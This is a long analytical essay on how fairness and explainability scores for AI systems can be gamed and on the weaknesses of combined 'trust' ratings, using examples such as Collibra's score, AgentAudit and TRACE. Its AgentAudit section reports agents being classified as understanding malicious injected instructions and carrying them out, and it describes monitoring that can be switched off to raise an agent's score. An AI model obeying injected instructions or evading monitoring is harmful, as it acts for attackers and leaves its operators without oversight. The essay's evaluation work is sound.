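The simplest safeguard is for the risk officer and the vendor to fix the formula, data, settings and number of runs in writing before anyone sees a result. This would bring the unfair system's chance of passing from 67% back to 20%. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests beforehand and document every analysis they run. They make a strong case that the problem is real, but that is not evidence that registration solves it.

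Fixing a test in advance may commit the parties to a poor one. If they find a mistake later, they should be able to correct it, provided they report the results of both versions. A fixed test also gives the vendor a target to train towards. New York's experience suggests that fixing the formula is not enough, because employers still decided whether their tool was covered and whether to publish. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. No ratio should exceed 1 under the city's rules, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

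If people can't agree on one version of a test, the vendor could report the results of all of them, as *One Model Many Scores* proposes. The risk officer would then see whether a good result depended on one convenient setting. But she would have to read dozens of scores and decide which versions were sensible, and the vendor could still leave out unfavorable ones.

Another option is to keep one metric secret until the vendor has submitted its final system. If the secret test is independent of the five public ones, an unfair system has about a 13% chance of passing both stages (67% of 20%). The secret test would also reject one in ten fair systems. Vendors may reasonably object to being judged by a standard they could not prepare for, and the metric will probably stay secret for only one round.

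The result can depend heavily on which metric is kept secret. In the brain scan study, an assessor who held back the insertion score would have confirmed the improvement, while one who held back the deletion score would have rejected it. A correct explanation can also score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, as with the loan guarantor, so a vendor told to satisfy the first could fail the second without having done anything wrong. It would usually be fairer to publish the claim and the formula and keep only the test cases secret. At the bank, vendors would know that reviewers had to spot models that use ethnicity, but would not see the models in advance.

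Direct access to the model allows a more thorough test, because the assessor chooses the cases, runs the test and sees every result, but it is also the hardest to get. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors typically can't see the inner workings or training data of software they rent from a vendor. Local Law 144 doesn't help them, because its rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An assessor with access also needs staff who can use it, and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement that limits what she can tell the public.

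Some evidence suggests that looking beyond the summary figures is useful. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the auditors followed people through each stage of the process, they found five disparities, including ratios of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with middling salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. Checking more subgroups turns up more gaps by chance, but these two were too large for chance to be a likely explanation. *Applied and Filtered* covers a single case and does not show whether access would expose a vendor trying to look good. The Comptroller's 17 potential problems suggest that a careful second reading of published documents can also help, at much lower cost.

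*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, May 2026) proposes that researchers publish a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, with each new explanation metric. One field is for validation evidence, which covers how much the metric changes with its settings, how stable it is and how well it correlates with related metrics. In another field, for "gaming risk", researchers describe how an explanation method could score highly without being any better. A risk officer could ask vendors for both fields and treat a blank validation field as a warning.

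The card's main burden is the time it takes to complete, and Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that language models could draft the factual parts. A bigger weakness is that the people who fill it in want others to use the metric. The card also describes a metric rather than a particular result, so it would not reveal that a vendor had reported only the best of ten runs.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose the card but do not test whether it makes inflated scores less common. Their own worked example shows that a completed card can mislead. It covers the deletion score, on which lower is better, but in the gaming-risk field they warn of methods that achieve a "high" score. The template has no field for which direction is good, so a reader could think a high deletion score is good.

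A fair trial of any of these safeguards would give several teams the same data and a bonus for a high fairness score, but require only some of them to follow the safeguard. The organisers would then recalculate each system's score on applicants no team had seen. If the safeguard worked, the scores of the teams that followed it would drop less from what they had reported. The bank can run a rough version of this trial by recalculating each vendor's scores on live applications after six months. A change in the mix of applicants could lower one vendor's scores, but if nearly every vendor's scores fall after approval, the bank would have reason to suspect its approval process.

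## Combining scores into one trust rating

The last figure on the imaginary bank's dashboard is a trust score of 81 out of 100. A combined score keeps any faults in the scores that go into it, and the formula that combines them can add more. Before looking for these faults, the risk officer has to know whether the 81 describes trust or trustworthiness.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's attitude toward a system, which is different from the system's own trustworthiness. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a trustworthy system as one that meets documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, bias and explanation. A friendlier interface might make loan officers trust a model more, but it wouldn't help the model meet any of those commitments.

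Ideally, people's confidence in a system matches what it can do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls this calibrated trust, and calls too much confidence overtrust and too little undertrust. Detecting either requires separate scores for trust and trustworthiness. Suppose loan officers' trust in a model is 90 and its trustworthiness is 30. The average is 60, the same as for a model that scores 60 on both, but the officers are relying on the first model when they should be checking it. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, plots separate estimates of trust and trustworthiness and the gap between them.

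### A rating built from records

Collibra, which sells software for managing data and AI, offers one such rating, the *AI trust score*. The launch page presents the score as help with the question "Can this AI system be trusted?" According to the help page, the score is a weighted average of several parts that each run from 0 to 100.

Collibra scores a use of AI, such as deciding consumer loans, separately from the model behind it. Suppose the bank has filled in the records for both but has not linked the use to the model. With equal weights, the score for the use is 54. Adding the link raises it to 82, one point above the figure on the bank's dashboard.

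| Part | What earns the points | Before the link | After the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | An owner, a description and a link to a model | 60 | 100 |
| Lifecycle progress | Reaching the last stage of the project | 100 | 100 |
| Risk rating | Low 100, medium 50, high 10, not assessed 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Data assets | A link to at least one set of data | 100 | 100 |
| Linked technology | The average trust score of the linked models | 0 | 100 |
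| Average | | 54 | 82 |

Adding the link doesn't change the model's decisions. It raises the rating by 28 points because it completes the documentation of both the use and the model, and brings the model's own score into the total.

The use that scored 82 is also rated high risk. If nobody had assessed the risk, the score would be 80. Collibra awards the 10 points for completing an assessment, which is reasonable for a record of paperwork but odd for a measure of trustworthiness.

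Customers choose the weights and which score ranges appear as red, orange and green, as Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings* explains. If the bank gave the risk rating four times the weight of each of the other parts, the score would fall from 82 to 55. If it set that weight to zero, the score would be 100. A supervisor therefore can't compare two banks' scores without seeing their settings.

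The formula uses evidence of behaviour only for versions of AI agents, where it includes the percentage of monitoring checks the agent passed over the past seven days. But the software leaves this percentage out when monitoring is off. With equal weights, an agent with full marks for its records and a pass rate of 40% scores 85, and switching off monitoring raises its score to 100.

The help pages also give conflicting rules about personal data. According to one page, a model earns points if its data include personal information, while according to the others it earns them once somebody has recorded whether the data include any. The second rule makes more sense, but a customer should check which one the software follows.

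The score could therefore be a reasonable measure of how complete a company's records are and how far a project has progressed. It can't show that a model treats applicants fairly or that its explanations are accurate, because no part of the formula measures either. It sets a low bar even for records, since any description counts as long as the field isn't empty. Users can also inflate the score by moving projects to later stages early, which Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* warns them not to do.

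### What the weights decide

Other ratings do combine measurements of the system, and they also depend on the weights. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for fairness, 0.4 for explanation and 0.6 for robustness (how well it performs on disturbed inputs), and system B scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Weights for fairness, explanation and robustness | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
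| One third each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

A vendor could make either system win just by changing the weights. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticises a public leaderboard for ranking language models by a plain average, which ignores what users care about, and recommends sampling many possible preferences instead. If every set of weights is equally likely, A comes first 54% of the time and B 46%. A manager could conclude from this that neither system is better overall until somebody decides what matters.

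The published weights may differ from the ones the formula applies. *CRiDiT* estimates human trust from people's behaviour, with a weight of 0.7, and from what they report, with a weight of 0.3. But it squares the weights and rescales them to sum to 1, so the effective weights are about 0.845 and 0.155.

Economists and statisticians have dealt with these problems for decades when ranking countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that they act as rates of exchange in a weighted sum. Under the first set of weights above, a gain of 0.1 in fairness makes up for a loss of 0.2 in explanation. A bank might consider fairness twice as important as explanation and still not accept that trade.

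*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes whether the parts share a scale from whether a gain on one may offset a failure on another. Scoring both parts from 0 to 1 does not answer either question. For example, a 0.05 rise in an impact ratio need not be as large an improvement as the same rise in a clarity rating.

Some conclusions hold even when the weights change. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on technology using five weighting methods. Finland came first or joint first under all five, while Norway ranged from 5th to 16th. A vendor who ran the same check could tell customers which comparisons between systems depend on the weights.

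### Strengths that hide failures

Averaging also lets a system offset a disastrous result with good ones elsewhere. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.25. A system that scores 0 for fairness and 1 for everything else gets 0.75, more than a system that scores 0.70 on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that such a pair of systems exists for any weighted average of two or more parts, if every part has a positive weight. It concludes that a combined score may be used to rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

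Designers have several ways to limit this. Systems A and B tie under equal weights, so they show what each rule changes:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Average, but no more than 0.50 if any part is below 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| At least 0.50 required on every part | Fail | Pass |

A geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises uneven results. In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another scores 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The first country also has a good reason to work on its weaknesses, since raising one of its 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%. But high scores can still make up for a very low one. A system with 0.1 for fairness and 1 for the other two parts has a geometric mean of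 0.46, slightly higher than a system with 0.45 on all three.

Minimum levels prevent this completely, but an error in a single score can then fail the whole system. If a sound system has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent minimums, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

### A cap in practice

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust score for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. A program uses the record of a finished task to produce ten scores out of 100, for things like planning, choosing the right tool and resisting attacks. The trust score is a weighted sum of these, with weights between 0.06 and 0.15, but it is capped at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less for security, for reporting its tools' results faithfully or for keeping to the expected steps.

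The cap prevents nine good scores from masking one terrible score, but it also makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. An agent that scores 30 for faithful reporting and 100 for everything else gets a total of 94.4. If it scored 29.9 for faithful reporting, its total would be 30. Another language model helps score faithfulness, so a tiny change in that model's output could lower the agent's total by 64 points.

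The team tested five models on nine tasks, running each task once. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6. GPT-5 hit the cap on two tasks, and on the other seven the averages were 95.6 and 95.0, so nearly all of the difference comes from two runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge and might have favoured its own work.

The cap also misses some serious failures because it doesn't depend on the alignment score, which covers whether the model reasons soundly about harmful requests. An agent with 0 for alignment and 100 for everything else would get 90.

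The program also classifies how each agent behaved, and these classifications often conflict with the total scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81 on a banking task, the same as the bank's trust score, yet the program classified it as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same classification on an email task, where it scored 91. GPT-5 scored 30 on that email task, but the program judged that it had avoided the attack, though only because it failed to understand the task.

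The classes may be wrong, since the program also flagged two models for obeying a malicious instruction on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Checking them would require comparing both the classes and the totals with human judgments. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that the weights still need calibrating. Their reports show all ten scores beside the total, so readers can at least see which part was low.

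### Counting the failures

Another way to keep an average from hiding failures is to count them. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, defines the "explainability debt" of a system as the decisions for which no available explanation is good enough. Each explanation first gets a quality score:

Q = 0.5 × EC + 0.3 × CMC + 0.2 × TS

EC is the share of the variation in predictions that the eight leading inputs account for. CMC is how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of inputs. TS is how similar the explanations for comparable decisions stay from week to week. For a sample of N decisions, the debt score is:

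EDS = (number of decisions whose best Q is below 0.75) / N

If 115 of 500 decisions have no explanation that reaches 0.75, the score is 0.23. The averaging now happens inside Q, where it can still hide a problem. A decision with maximum scores for EC and TS passes even if the agreement between SHAP and LIME is only 0.17.

Pathak's evidence is a year-long case study of a fraud-detection system whose accuracy stayed at about 98% while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. According to Pathak, a trend line at week 26 predicted that the score would pass a limit of 0.25 in week 50, and it passed the limit in week 52. But his results put the score at 0.23 in week 52, below the limit. His reported slope of 0.008 a week would have taken the score from 0.17 in week 26 to 0.25 by week 36. The scores in his table rise by only about 0.0024 a week, and at that rate the score would reach the limit around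 week 59.

The finding he considers most important has a similar problem. He reports that transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but accounted for 0.18 of the 0.23. A group containing 12% of all decisions can't account for 18% of them. The study deliberately oversampled large transactions, which could explain this, but then the debt score within that group should be about 0.38, not the reported 0.62.

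Pathak did test the weights, and changing them by 20% moved the debt score by less than 0.02. That is generally reassuring, but the final score was only 0.02 from the limit. The framework also includes a monthly check on whether experts accept the explanations, but he gives no acceptance rates. Those would show whether a Q of 0.75 is related to whether a regulator would find an explanation adequate. He leaves for future work whether a company could lower its debt score without improving anything.

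The idea is worth testing better. Counting failures separately for the largest transactions shows an overseer where to look. Another of Pathak's rules requires every sampled decision in a critical group to pass, which prevents good results on small transactions from hiding bad ones on large ones.

### How certain a combined score is

Sampling error in the component scores carries over into the combined score, and the errors in different components are often correlated. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) work out the consequences for a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. Accuracy is how well the model's ranking of cases matches the real outcomes, explainability is how much its predictions depend on the declared inputs, and robustness is how stable those predictions are when the inputs are disturbed. They take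 the name "compliance score" from earlier papers and treat the score as a statistical summary.

Analysts usually calculate all three parts on the same test cases. If an unusually easy sample makes every part look better, the errors add up and the total is less certain than it seems. If a sample improves one part and worsens another, the errors partly cancel. When the parts contribute equally to the uncertainty, the correct interval compares with one that assumes independent errors as follows:

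correct width / width assuming independence = √(1 + (p − 1) × r)

Here p is the number of parts and r is the average correlation between their errors. With three parts, the correct interval is about 26% wider if r is 0.3 and about 23% narrower if r is −0.2.

For single models trained on German Credit, assuming independence changed the interval's width by about 3% at most. The effect was larger when the team multiplied the scores of two models, 0.913 and 0.906, to represent a chain of two agents. The result was 0.827, with a 95% interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Because the two scores had a correlation of 0.71, assuming independence gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which was 23.6% too narrow. With a pass mark of 0.79, someone using the narrower interval would wrongly conclude that the chain clearly passed. The chain was only an illustration, since neither model used the other's output.

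The choice of formula mattered much more than these corrections. The same logistic regression model scored 0.631 with an ordinary mean, 0.535 with a geometric mean and 0.699 with a quadratic mean, which favours high values. The three 95% intervals don't overlap. With a pass mark of 0.60, the model would clearly pass with the ordinary and quadratic means and clearly fail with the geometric mean. The intervals help judge whether a score would change with new test cases, but each is calculated for one fixed formula. Sokolov and colleagues propose a dated certificate that records the formula, the type of disturbance and the correlations along with the score, so that a buyer can see the assumptions behind the interval.

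### What a rating can do without measuring a trait

A defender of trust ratings could accept all of these criticisms and still argue that the ratings are useful. Suppose the bank has 400 AI projects and 60 of them have no named owner. A manager who sorts the projects by a score like Collibra's might find many of the 60 within minutes. Naming an owner is worthwhile however trustworthy the model is, because someone must be responsible for switching it off if it starts refusing the wrong people. The rating is a formative index, so using it this way doesn't require believing in a hidden trait. Inflated scores are also less of a worry, because staff who raise the score by naming owners and linking records are doing the work the score is meant to encourage.

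This is a good argument for using the rating as a to-do list. The rating may also help predict a limited outcome, which *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes a score can do without measuring any single ability. Ferrario also sees a combined figure as a way to monitor whether a system as a whole still meets its commitments when some of its results rise and others fall.

But the defence doesn't justify calling the number "trust", which makes people more likely to use it for decisions it can't support. It also doesn't show that the bank needs a total, since a plain list of projects without owners would direct attention just as well. The total adds an order of priority, which depends on the weights, so its defenders should show that the order is useful.

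Several of the ten steps in the OECD handbook for building a combined indicator describe evidence that combined trust ratings lack. The builder should define what the indicator covers, justify the weights, decide whether strengths may offset weaknesses, test how much the results depend on these choices, and compare the indicator with outcomes it does not include.

| Rating | Where the weights come from | Tests of other weights or formulas | Comparison with an outside outcome |
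|---|---|---|---|
| Collibra | The customer | None reported | None reported |
| AgentAudit | The developers' defaults | None reported | None reported |
| TRACE | Consultation with compliance staff | Changed the weights by 20% | One audit, with no figures for expert acceptance |
| SAFE AI | Equal weights | Compared four formulas | None reported |

Where outcomes are available, developers can use them to set the weights. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) does this for a score that rates a model's individual answers. It fits the weights of eight signals to validation data, then checks whether the results hold up when the weights change. A bank rating whole models would find this harder, because it would have far fewer examples to fit the weights to.

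The handbook gives an example of an outside comparison by linking its technology index to national income, a link that accounts for 47% of the differences between the countries it compares. It warns that such a link doesn't show which causes which, and that analysts should first remove any part that the indicator and the outcome share. The bank could compare its trust scores with the number of refusals it later had to reverse, provided nobody had used earlier reversals to set the risk rating.

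The bank could also test the claim that a rating directs attention. The managers of 200 randomly chosen projects would see the rating, and the managers of the other 200 would get a list of missing records. After six months, the bank would count how many gaps each group had closed and how many serious faults it had found. If the lists worked as well as the rating, the bank could drop the rating.
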